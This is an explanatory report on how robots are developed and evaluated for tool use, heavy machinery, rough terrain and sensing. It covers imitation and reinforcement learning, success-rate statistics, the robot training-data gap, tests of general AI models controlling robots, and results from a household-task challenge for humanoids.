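# Robots in skilled physical work: tool use, heavy machinery, rough terrain and sensing, now and in forecast

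## Four kinds of physical skill and how progress in them is judged

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* roughly defines a robot as a machine that senses itself or its surroundings and acts physically on the world. The definition covers machines as different as surgical instruments that a doctor steers, self-driving cars and excavators. Factories have used robot arms since the second half of the twentieth century, mostly at fixed stations with every part in a known position. Much of the skilled work that people do with their hands and with heavy machines happens elsewhere, on ground and with materials that nobody has arranged for a robot. Four abilities matter most for this work.

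Driving a screw is an example of tool use. The robot has to pick up the screwdriver, seat its tip in the screw, push and turn at the same time, and stop before it strips the thread. Roboticists count this as manipulation, which means changing the position or state of objects by touching them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of research on multi-fingered robot hands, puts tool use in its own category because a stable grasp can still be the wrong one. For example, a hand that holds a hammer firmly by the head cannot drive a nail with it. Contact is also difficult to handle because a finger can push on an object but not pull it, the equations of motion change form whenever a finger touches or lets go, and the hand often blocks the camera's view of the work.

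Loading a truck with an excavator requires control of a heavy machine. The operator, whether a person or a computer, moves a boom, an arm and a bucket through hydraulics that respond with some lag. The soil's resistance becomes clear only once the bucket is in it, and every scoop changes the shape of the pile. The operator must also swing each load over the side of the truck without hitting it.

Carrying a crate up a rocky slope tests movement over rough ground with a payload, the weight a robot carries in addition to its own. The load shifts the robot's balance, stones roll underfoot, and the battery has to last to the top. Moving around usually requires less precision than handling objects. As Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for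 a glass. Loose rock removes part of that advantage, because a foot that lands ten centimetres off may well slip.

Spotting a person through dust is a sensing skill, which produces a judgement rather than a movement. Dust scatters visible light and laser scanner beams, so a machine may also need radar or a heat camera. If the detector misses someone, that person may be killed. False alarms only stop the machine, but if they are frequent, the owner will eventually switch the detector off. Any claim about sensing therefore needs both the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

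### Scripted, teleoperated and autonomous machines

A scripted machine repeats movements that an engineer programmed in advance, like the factory arm that welds the same joint on thousands of car frames. Such an arm may well use sensors to correct its path, but it has almost nothing to decide because engineers design the workspace together with the robot so that surprises rarely occur, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains. A teleoperated machine, such as many surgical robots, is steered by a person from a distance. The large majority of industrial robots in use are scripted or teleoperated, according to Rivière and Denain.

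An autonomous machine senses, decides and acts without a person steering, though someone may still set the task or answer a call for help. Under supervised autonomy, a person stands ready to take over, in the cab or beside the machine. An operator-free machine has nobody in the cab and calls a remote person if it gets stuck. An excavator could look much the same from the roadside whether it was replaying a stored digging motion, following a joystick in an office fifty kilometres away, or using its own sensors to find the pile and the truck and plan each scoop.

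Film makes the confusion worse. In November 2026 the Chinese company Unitree published a video of humanoid robots that punch, run and somersault. Operators in sensor straps and gloves made the movements and the robots copied them 80 to 100 milliseconds later, UA.News reported in *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026). Unitree said that this was teleoperation, but the delay lasts only two or three frames of film, and a viewer would have little chance of recognizing the teleoperation if the operator were cropped out.

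Video editing can make a robot look more capable than it is by cutting out failed attempts or speeding up the footage. Rivière and Denain found robot footage sped up by as much as ten times, and one clip whose speed varied so much that they could hardly estimate the robot's pace. A scripted robot can also look autonomous if someone puts each part back in the same place before every take. A demonstration is more credible if it is filmed in one uncut shot at normal speed, with the number of attempts reported and a clear statement of who was in control. It also helps if a person moves the part partway through, because a robot replaying a stored motion would then miss it.

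### How a robot learns a task

Roboticists call the program that turns sensor readings into movements a policy. Gammelli and colleagues write it as π(u | x), which assigns a probability to each possible action u given the state x. For the screw-driving arm, x would include the camera images and joint angles, and u would be the next small motion of each joint. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but in current research it is more often a trained neural network.

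Imitation learning trains the network to copy people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of tests for humanoid robots explains that somebody teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, each recorded moment pairs a situation with the expert's action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that training then adjusts the network to make the average difference between its actions and the expert's as small as possible. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source software library, gives two reasons to prefer imitation learning on real machines: nobody has to express the goal as a number, and the robot does less risky experimenting.

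The weakness of behavioural cloning is drift. Small errors in a robot's actions accumulate, as the essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* points out. If the screwdriver lands two millimetres off, the camera shows a scene that no demonstration contained, and the robot's next action is worse. Behavioural cloning also treats the demonstrator's actions as correct, so a robot trained on clumsy demonstrations will be clumsy too.

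Reinforcement learning trains the robot with a score, called the reward, instead of human examples. The robot tries different actions, and training shifts the policy towards those that led to higher rewards. The aim is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Often the reward comes only at the end (the screw is in, or it isn't), which makes it hard to tell which of several hundred earlier movements helped. The robot also has to keep trying unfamiliar actions, or it will settle on the first mediocre method that brings some reward. On a thirty-tonne excavator, this experimentation is dangerous to anyone nearby.

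So engineers usually run the trial and error in a simulator, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings. Simulators can also supply demonstrations, so they serve both methods of learning. Abuelsamen describes the common recipe for robot hands, in which thousands of simulated copies practise in parallel, with access to facts that a real robot cannot sense directly, such as an object's exact position and friction. Engineers then train a "student" policy to reproduce the learned behaviour from camera images and joint readings alone, and put it on the real hand. Performance tends to drop on the real hand, a loss known as the simulation-to-reality gap. Simulators get friction, contact and sensor noise partly wrong, and Stanford University notes that they favour the situations their builders prepared for.

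Many developers now start with a robot foundation model, a large network that they pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks, often with demonstrations. One common type is the vision-language-action model, which Anthropic describes as taking camera images and an instruction as input and producing arm motions as output.

### The measures

Success rate is the share of attempts in which the machine completes the task, so it depends heavily on what counts as completion. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, ask for a stated time limit and for rules on retries, aborted runs and human help. A 90% success rate with retries, for example, is a weaker result than 90% at the first attempt. The success check can also be faulty. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) reports that five of 200 scenes in a simulated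 benchmark registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%.

Small failure rates compound over long tasks. A machine that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a ten-step job only about 60% of the time.

The reliability of a measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Of the 113 research papers on robot hands that Abuelsamen reviewed, only 70 reported that number, and among papers that stated how many real-robot trials they ran per condition, the most common number was ten. According to *RoboLab* (2026), which presents a simulated benchmark, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials and about 10 after a hundred. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one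 that succeeds 70% of the time takes roughly 356 trials of each. They also give a rule of thumb for very reliable machines: after n attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Scoring partial progress helps when trials are scarce. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that it distinguished competing policies sooner than scoring only success or failure.

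Cycle time is the time for one repetition of the task. A slow machine can still be worth having because it may work 20 hours a day, as Rivière and Denain observe. At a third of human speed, it would do about as much in 20 hours as a person does in six hours and 40 minutes.

The intervention rate is how often a person must step in, per hour or per task, and it largely determines how much labour a machine saves. If each machine needs three minutes of help every half hour, one person can look after at most ten machines, and fewer in practice because calls for help overlap. If each machine needs those three minutes only every five hours, the maximum is a hundred. Gao and colleagues warn that reports overstate autonomy when they leave out this human effort. Resets, such as putting blocks back after a trial, also count as effort.

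Uptime is the number of hours a machine is fit to work, and it is best reported alongside the hours the machine was scheduled to work. A long continuous run does not establish uptime without a record of failures, maintenance and human support.

Generalisation is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Gao and colleagues describe a benchmark with separate levels of generalisation for new placements, new combinations, unseen objects and entirely unseen tasks. For an excavator, the equivalents might be a truck parked at another angle, a different soil or a different site. Rivière and Denain call this transfer and advise readers to assume there is none unless a demonstration explicitly shows it. That seems right, because a developer can easily rehearse a demonstration with one key and one lock.

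Cost per unit of work is total spending divided by the work completed, such as screws driven, tonnes loaded or crates delivered. Total spending includes the cost of failed attempts and a share of the cost of training. For example, a hypothetical robot arm that costs $10 an hour and attempts 60 screws an hour with 90% success drives 54 screws at about 18.5 cents each. If a worker paid $30 an hour then spends a minute fixing each of the six failures, the cost rises to nearly 22 cents per screw for all 60.

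### Five stages from laboratory to routine use

Rivière and Denain use a five-stage scale to describe the state of a whole task rather than of one machine. They apply it to whichever robot does the task best, whatever its shape. The steps in the right-hand column follow from their definitions and from their reasons for placing individual tasks on the scale.

| Stage | Meaning | Evidence that moves a task up |
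|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task; core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings | Demonstrations of the separate skills, even slow or clumsy ones |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills exist, under severe constraints | Most of the skills at reasonable reliability, preferably in long unedited runs |
| Validated in lab | Most required abilities work reasonably reliably in controlled surroundings | Work at a real site for real users |
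| Pilot deployment | Real use, within a limited area or range of operation | Commercial work of proven value that meets the field's safety and quality thresholds |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | |

A task's stage depends on how the task is worded. Rivière and Denain placed furniture assembly at the lowest stage in February 2026 because tool use and the handling of varied parts remained unproven. The task would look easier if the wording allowed pre-drilled planks and a human to drive the screws. The scale also doesn't measure how wide a range of settings a robot can work in. A robot can reach the production stage in a warehouse built around it and still be useless in another warehouse.

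Evidence for the most reliable robots is also sometimes indirect. Laboratories publish success rates, but companies with working fleets often publish none, so Rivière and Denain sometimes infer high reliability from customers' continued use of a machine, or rely on interviews with roboticists. Inferring reliability from continued use is reasonable, since few firms pay for years for a machine that keeps failing, but it gives no figure that anyone can check.

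### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show which quantities limit learning, and sometimes by how much, but it rarely yields a date without measured inputs. A controlled experiment establishes that a machine did a stated task under stated conditions, and matched trials can show which of two methods did better. Field trials add weather, mud and chance mishaps, but usually have few repetitions. Sensor measurements give ranges and error rates, but don't show whether the machine acts sensibly on the signal. Contests test hardware and software together under common rules. Benchmarks allow the comparisons over time that trend lines depend on, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains that physical tasks are hard to score repeatably because surroundings are unpredictable and hardware differs. People also start to cheat once a score matters, according to the essay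 *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*. Working records from mines or warehouses are the best evidence of what machines can do in commercial use, provided that they include interventions and downtime, but their owners choose what to release. Sales are a poor substitute, since most buyers of humanoids so far have wanted them for research or marketing, according to Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up*. Forecasts record what informed people expect, and the accuracy of earlier forecasts shows how far to trust them. A production model can estimate how many robots factories could build under given assumptions, but judging how well those robots would do a task such as driving screws requires other evidence.

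## Arguments from theory about how fast machines can learn physical skill

By 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm and hand stacking blocks. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that the most common robot hand today is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. Roboticists disagree about why progress has been so slow, and so they expect anything from decades of further struggle to a few years of collecting data.

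### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. His explanation was that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does both with large, efficient circuits that people are not aware of using. He guessed that abstract reasoning is less than 100,000 years old, and argued that it feels difficult because the brain is poorly built for it. If the effort needed to reproduce a skill in a machine grows with the amount of evolution behind it, computers should master reasoning long before manual skills.

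The weak point in this argument is the assumption that older skills are harder to reproduce. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet computers played draughts for more than half a century before they could write a decent page. Walking is far older than handling tools, yet it has been easier for robots. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that simulated training data work well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but are notoriously unreliable for manipulation. Recognising objects by sight is also ancient, yet computers have become good at it since 2012.

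Moravec was describing programs whose rules engineers wrote by hand. A skill that nobody can put into words is hard to program that way, so the paradox explains the results of his own time fairly well. A learning system instead needs examples or a score, and how easily people can supply those has little to do with how long ago the skill evolved. The AI newsletter Interconnects nonetheless used the paradox to predict that robotics would not take off despite larger models and better low-level control. The paradox still holds only as a point about data, because people write down much of their reasoning but have rarely needed to write down how to hold a cup.

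### Brooks on touch

Figure and Tesla, two makers of humanoid robots, announced in 2025 that they would train their machines on video of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras while they do tasks such as folding shirts. Brooks thinks this training cannot produce dexterity because the video leaves out touch.

Brooks begins with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where networks trained on huge sets of examples have done best. He points out that in all these fields, engineers shaped the data before the main learning began. Speech software typically cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits them into frequency bands, using methods that go back to telephone engineering. Image software arranges pixels in a grid and looks for the same patterns everywhere in it, a design inspired by the visual cortex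 of cats and monkeys. Language software breaks text into about 50,000 kinds of word pieces, called tokens, and turns each into a list of numbers. Nobody has built a similar tradition of preparing data for touch. An engineer can record a voice and play it back on another continent, but cannot do that with the feel of a slipping glass. Brooks infers that dexterity needs the same groundwork before a network can learn it.

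Three cases are a small basis for a rule, and language is the least clear of them. Brooks counts the tokens and their numbers as human engineering, because the people who designed that step drew on what they knew about parts of words and their meanings. But he also explains that software learns both the tokens and the numbers from text. The lack of touch recordings is a real problem, but engineers have started working on it. Brooks describes an MIT rig in which a person's hand moves a robot hand mounted about ten centimetres away and feels resistance at the joints, while sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record the contact. Forberg (2026) reports in *The industrial keynotes were the substance* that the company DAIMON Robotics presented touch sensors and an accompanying new dataset at a humanoid robot conference in Stuttgart in September 2026. A speaker from MANUS, which makes motion-capture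 gloves, said at the same conference that recording how hands move is a solved problem but recording touch is not. He wanted four kinds of data from the fingertip: grip force, friction and the start of slipping, how far the object gives, and how the contact spreads.

Brooks also has to show that dexterity depends on touch. He notes that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles, fails to pick up a fallen match, and takes four times as long to light one. Because she still succeeds, the films are better evidence that touch makes fine work quick and sure than that the work is impossible without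 it. She also kept the feeling in the rest of her hand and the sense of force in her muscles, which a video would not have recorded.

The strongest evidence against Brooks comes from 15 household challenges for humanoids that Benjie Holson, his colleague at the robotics company Robust.AI, set in September 2025. Brooks's essay quotes Holson's list of what robots trained on demonstrations lacked: force feedback at the wrist, fine finger control, any sense of touch, and precision better than one to three centimetres. Holson chose tasks he thought would force developers to fix these shortcomings. Within months the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15, including turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, without force sensing. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. A camera on the wrist shows the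 rubber on the fingers deforming and the knife bending as it presses into the bread, and the policy can infer the force from those images.

This reply refutes the claim that a robot needs touch sensors for such tasks. It gives less support to Figure's and Tesla's plan to use video of human hands. Physical Intelligence trained its robot on demonstrations in which people steered the robot itself, so the recordings contained the robot's own movements and its view of its own fingers, which video of human hands lacks. Cameras also can't see the work when the hand blocks the view. When asked how a robot could find keys in a pocket, Holson said that nobody knows yet.

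Brooks also objects to the usual form of a policy, which maps current sensor readings to an immediate action. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Newer systems have moved some way towards plans. Physical Intelligence's π0, a vision-language-action model, produces one second of movement at a time, and developers can add a larger model to choose the subtasks.

### The 100,000-year data gap

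Holson's explanation for the key and the peanut butter was that developers "just throw more video demonstrations at it". Much of the dispute is therefore about how much data a general-purpose robot would need, and Goldberg has given the best-known estimate. He estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motor commands, which the internet does not contain. The largest such dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data, which teams had collected in under a year. At that rate, it would take on the order of 100,000 years to collect as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had.

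Goldberg took the reading time from a social media post by a researcher at Physical Intelligence, but it is about right. A large language model could plausibly be trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Reading that many words at 250 a minute, day and night, would take about 86,000 years.

The premise that useful data hardly exist outside robots is harder to settle. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it of people cooking, stacking and folding. But recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is still very difficult, and he doesn't expect a solution soon. He is also pessimistic about simulation for manipulation, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Developers who train robots on human video assume they need less precision than he thinks.

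The one-year figure is out of date, and it covered only data from people steering robots. According to the same essay, package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, had collected 22 years of data over four years of work. At the Stuttgart conference, the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot said it had more than 2 million hours of robot data, or about 228 years, plus 8 million hours of human-centred data, or about 913 years. Forberg, who reported these figures, runs a marketplace for robot data and has an interest in the subject. If AgiBot's count is right, its robot data now come to about 0.2% of Goldberg's target.

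The conclusion also depends on a constant rate, but the rate will rise if the number of robots grows. A hundred thousand years is about 876 million hours. The table shows how long fleets of two sizes would take to collect that many hours, at either 20 or three hours a day.

| Robots | Hours a day per robot | Hours collected a year | Years to reach 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 73 million | 12 |
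| 10,000 | 3 | 11 million | 80 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 730 million | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 110 million | 8 |

A battery life of three hours is more realistic for many humanoids at present. André Scholz of Siemens said in Stuttgart that most prototypes run for two to four hours. A bench-mounted arm that runs on mains power has no battery to recharge.

Someone also has to steer or supervise the robots while they collect data. If every hour needs a human operator, collecting 73 million hours a year takes about 36,500 people working 2,000 hours each. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, labour alone for the full 876 million hours would cost about $17.5 billion. Robots that already do paid work avoid most of this cost, but they first have to be good enough for someone to buy.

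Goldberg wants to solve this problem with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers build the robot from separate modules based on geometry and physics, test each one, and add learned components where they help. This makes the robot reliable enough to sell for one job, such as sorting packages, and as it works it collects data for related jobs, such as stacking them. He cites Ambi, whose machines have sorted over 100 million packages, and the robotaxi company Waymo. He agrees with the computer scientist Rich Sutton that general learning methods eventually beat human design, and disagrees only about how soon. His own company uses this approach, so he knows it first-hand and has a reason to favour it.

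### Whether the hours are comparable

Hours are a poor unit for comparing text with robot data. At 250 words a minute, an hour of reading covers about 20,000 tokens, and the author has usually left out the dull parts. A robot that records its joint positions 50 times a second takes 180,000 readings in an hour, most of them close copies of the one before. A welding arm's thousandth hour is nearly identical to its first, which is partly why factories save so little of this data. Joachim Fetzer of FMC3 Robotics told the Stuttgart audience that a training set from a production line is useful only for a limited time, because tools change and machines wear.

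Other considerations suggest that the target is too high. Language models learned law, chemistry and several dozen languages from those 100,000 years, and a robot that loads dishwashers needs to learn none of that from its own experience. As Holson points out, it can start from a model that has already learned what a teapot is. Learning one skill in one setting also takes little data. The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA trained a robot on a single cable-handling task with 240 trials, which took about four hours of steering the robot. A person of 18 has been awake for only about 105,000 hours, or 12 years, and can usually fold a shirt and use a screwdriver. Moravec might reply that evolution had already done most of the training.

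A scaling law would replace these guesses with a measured curve. For language models, the error on unseen text falls roughly as a power of the amount of data. A simple version is E = cN^(−α), where E is the error, N is the amount of data, and c and α are constants found by experiment. If α were 0.3, halving the error would take about ten times the data. Robotics has no standard law of this kind yet, as the blogger ameliakmichael noted in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* in August 2026.

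In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues used more than 40,000 demonstrations to study how well policies work in new places and with new objects. They found that performance followed a rough power law in the number of places and objects in the training data, while more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people working for one afternoon collected enough varied data for policies on two tasks to succeed about 90% of the time in unfamiliar surroundings. Each policy handled only one task, so the curve may look different for a general-purpose robot. Still, the result is evidence against measuring training data in hours alone. Ten thousand robots in one chain of identical warehouses would collect enough hours to close Goldberg's gap, but their data would lack most of the variety that robots need to work elsewhere.

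Holson gave a more pessimistic rule of thumb, telling Scientific American that each step towards generalisation, such as coping with a different table or different lighting, seems to take ten times more data. By that rule, 876 million hours, which is 438 times AgiBot's 2 million, would cover fewer than three further steps, and nobody knows how many a general-purpose robot needs.

Each step may become easier, however. According to Clark in *Import AI 466*, the start-up Sunday reported that improvements made with small amounts of data from its own robots carried over to homes the robots had never seen, and carried over better as its pretrained model got stronger. Computing power does not seem to be the limit. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest manipulation models train on roughly 1% of the computing used for the leading AI models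 in other fields.

### Whether general AI models will carry robots forward

Some writers expect sufficiently intelligent AI to "solve robotics". Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticises this assumption for overlooking the shortage of training data. Up to the summer of 2026, the evidence gave the optimists little support. New frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) had little effect on robots, and ameliakmichael described robot progress as only weakly coupled to progress in those models. Robot models contain a small language model, with about 3 billion parameters in π0 and 7 billion in Figure's Helix. Once that component can follow an instruction and find the cup on the table, a better one does not improve the arm's movement.

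The same essay lists ways this could change. Frontier models might control robots themselves, build simulators with realistic friction, extract movements from existing video, or invent better training methods. Any of these could bypass the slow collection of robot data, in which case a forecast based on past robot data would be too pessimistic. The author concedes that robots may need more real-world data than frontier models could get, and that coding agents had not yet sped up robotics dramatically.

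**Direct control.** Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found in *Claude plays robotics* that the best general model in July 2026 completed 5.5% of a set of simulated kitchen tasks when it moved a robot arm directly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about two weeks after the essay on weak coupling appeared. The testing group Robocurve told the newsletter Understanding Robots that the success rate for putting a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra (*OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The release of a general model had changed what robots could do, so the claim of weak coupling needs revising, at least for simple handling. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark that Astra briefly led, it did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise manipulation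 (Understanding Robots, *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*).

Speed is the larger obstacle. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while the models computed their responses. Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models managed one every two and a half to five seconds. Astra also stops for seconds between movements. A large model could instead supervise a small, fast one such as π0, which needs only 73 milliseconds to produce a second of movement. But on familiar tasks, adding a supervisor made the small model do worse, whichever general model Berman and colleagues tried, because the supervisor overrode good movements. On new tasks that the small model failed on its own, the strongest supervisors helped a little.

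Phillip Isola (2026) makes a different case for rapid progress in *Robot-Use Agents*. Engineers now adapt a model to each type of robot and usually run it on the machine. Isola argues that a general model in the cloud could operate any robot with an internet connection, so every improvement would reach all of them at once. He accepts that robots run this way still perform far worse than those with dedicated software. He expects ability to spread faster, but the best robots could still improve at the same pace as before.

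**Writing robot software.** Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether a language model helps people program robots. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none robotics experts, into two teams of four and asked them to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use the company's model, Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks and the other completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the team without it pursued a wrong approach until the organisers gave it a hint. The team without Claude was quicker at writing its control program and tracking the robot's position. The test involved only two teams and one day, so the exact ratio of their times means little. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing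 it probably slowed them more than it would slow other people.

In the follow-up, *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher only plugged in the laptop and approved commands. The model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. It still could not get the ball back to the start, which takes quick corrections as the ball rolls off course, although a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that could.

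Neither experiment asked the model to train a policy for the robot's joints, the task that the shortage of data hinders. Berman and colleagues tested this on simple control problems, and nearly all models did worse training a policy than writing the controller as ordinary code. Models also rely on software that people have already written, according to the headline of The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*. There is therefore fairly good evidence that general models save programmers' time, but little evidence that they produce better learned skills.

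**Planning long jobs.** Planning ought to be the easiest part of physical work for a language model. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that general-purpose agents are sufficient for manipulation tasks that are mostly planning. Whole jobs are much harder. Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test published in November 2026, gave nine models 16 complete workflows in places such as cafés and warehouses. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five using free-floating grippers and a movable camera, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. No model finished any when it had to control a simulated robot's arms and joints. The jobs were the same in both setups, so the drop came from the added difficulty of controlling the robot's body.

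Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) found a similar split between tasks with one simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano or adding on an abacus. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

General models could also help fill the data gap by replacing the people who steer robots to produce training data. Berman and colleagues suggest that even occasional successes might make useful training data. Slowness limits this too. In one Robocurve test, Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to do a task that a specialised model did in seven seconds, or 60 times as long. At that pace, 10,000 robots running 20 hours a day would record the equivalent of about 1.2 million hours of normal-speed work in a year, even if every attempt succeeded. AgiBot says it already has more data than that.

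## Experiments on hand skills and tool use

Rivière and Denain report that by February 2026 every leading company working on the hardest manipulation tasks started from a pretrained model. They cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison in which an adapted general model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks. The comparison included 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. Most of the recent experiments with tools therefore test models of this kind.

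### From camera image to movement

Physical Intelligence's π0, released in October 2024, is worth explaining in detail because its successors did most of the tasks in Holson's household challenge. It is built on an ordinary vision-language model trained on pictures and text from the web. The software splits each camera image into small patches and the written instruction into pieces, then turns each patch and piece into a list of numbers. The network compares all these lists with one another, so the word "sponge" affects how it processes the patches that show a sponge. The network also takes in the robot's joint angles.

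The company then pretrained π0 on about 10,000 hours of recordings of people steering robots, which covered 68 tasks and seven robot configurations, plus some public robot datasets. Each training example pairs the inputs at one moment with the movements of the following second. At 50 commands a second, a robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 50 × 14, or 700, numbers for that second. Roboticists call this block of numbers an action chunk. Predicting a whole chunk at once makes the motion smoother and reduces the buildup of small errors. But the robot cannot react to a surprise until the next chunk starts, so π0 usually carries out only about half of a chunk before it computes a new one.

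Predicting the chunk directly causes trouble when people do a task in more than one way. Suppose half of the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right. A network that minimises its average error will aim between the two paths, straight into the cup. π0 avoids this with a method called flow matching, which starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a plausible chunk. Let A be a demonstrated chunk, ε a chunk of random noise, and τ a number between 0 and 1. Training blends the two:

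A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives this blend together with o, which consists of the images, instruction and joint angles. Training adjusts the network to bring its output v(A_τ, o) as close as possible to A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot works, its computer draws fresh noise and adds a tenth of the network's output to it at each of ten steps.

For a single joint, the demonstrated angle might be 10 degrees and the noise −2. The correct output is then 12, and ten steps of 1.2 lead from −2 to 10. For a whole chunk, some random starts lead to the left-hand path and others to the right-hand path, and few end in the cup. Other models use diffusion, a related method in which the network learns to remove noise from a chunk a little at a time.

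After pretraining, the model can attempt many tasks but does the difficult ones badly. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the same training on demonstrations of a single task. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful demonstrations to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to Understanding AI (2026). The demonstrations totaled about eight hours, or nearly three minutes each.

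Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) addressed work in unfamiliar places, which the company considers the biggest challenge in robotics. The π0.5 model first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the sponge", then produces the movements for it. Its training data included recordings from about 100 homes.

A robot trained only by imitation is about as slow and clumsy as its demonstrations. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts, in a model called π*0.6, to raise both success rates and speed. A second network learns to estimate from the camera images how close the robot is to finishing. During training, each chunk of actions is labeled good if it brought the robot closer to finishing than expected, and bad if it did not. The policy learns from both kinds of labeled chunks, so it gets some use out of failed attempts that plain imitation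 would have to discard. In use, it always receives the "good" label. People also step in when an attempt goes wrong, and their corrections become training data.

### The Humanoid Olympics

*Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* divides Holson's 15 tasks into five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. An entry had to be an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson, and the first robot to complete a task won its medal. The table shows who had completed which tasks by January 2026. PI stands for Physical Intelligence.

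| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door with a lever handle (unclaimed) | Self-closing pull door with a lever handle (PI) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (PI) | Turn a sock inside out (PI) | Hang up a dress shirt after fixing a sleeve and fastening a button (unclaimed) |
| Basic tools | Clean a window with a spray bottle and paper towels (PI) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (PI) | Find the right key on a ring and turn it in a lock (PI, easier version) |
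| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog waste bag (PI) | Peel an orange without tools (unclaimed) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (PI) | Clean peanut butter off the gripper (PI) | Wash a greasy pan (PI) |

Physical Intelligence did ten of the tasks within about three and a half months. Scientific American counted 11, presumably including an orange that the robot peeled with a metal tool, which broke the rules. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) doesn't count the orange as a success. The task with a key was easier than the one Holson had set, in which someone would drop keys into the robot's hand and the robot would line up the right one without putting them down. The company's robot picked its key up from a table and used both grippers to turn it round.

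The robot needed only one successful run to earn a medal. On average, it succeeded in 52% of its attempts and completed 72% of each task. According to Understanding AI, it also took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. A robot that takes six times as long as a person and succeeds 52% of the time needs about 11.5 times as long per success, if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. In practice, someone also has to set up the task again after a failed attempt, for example with a clean slice of bread, which adds more time.

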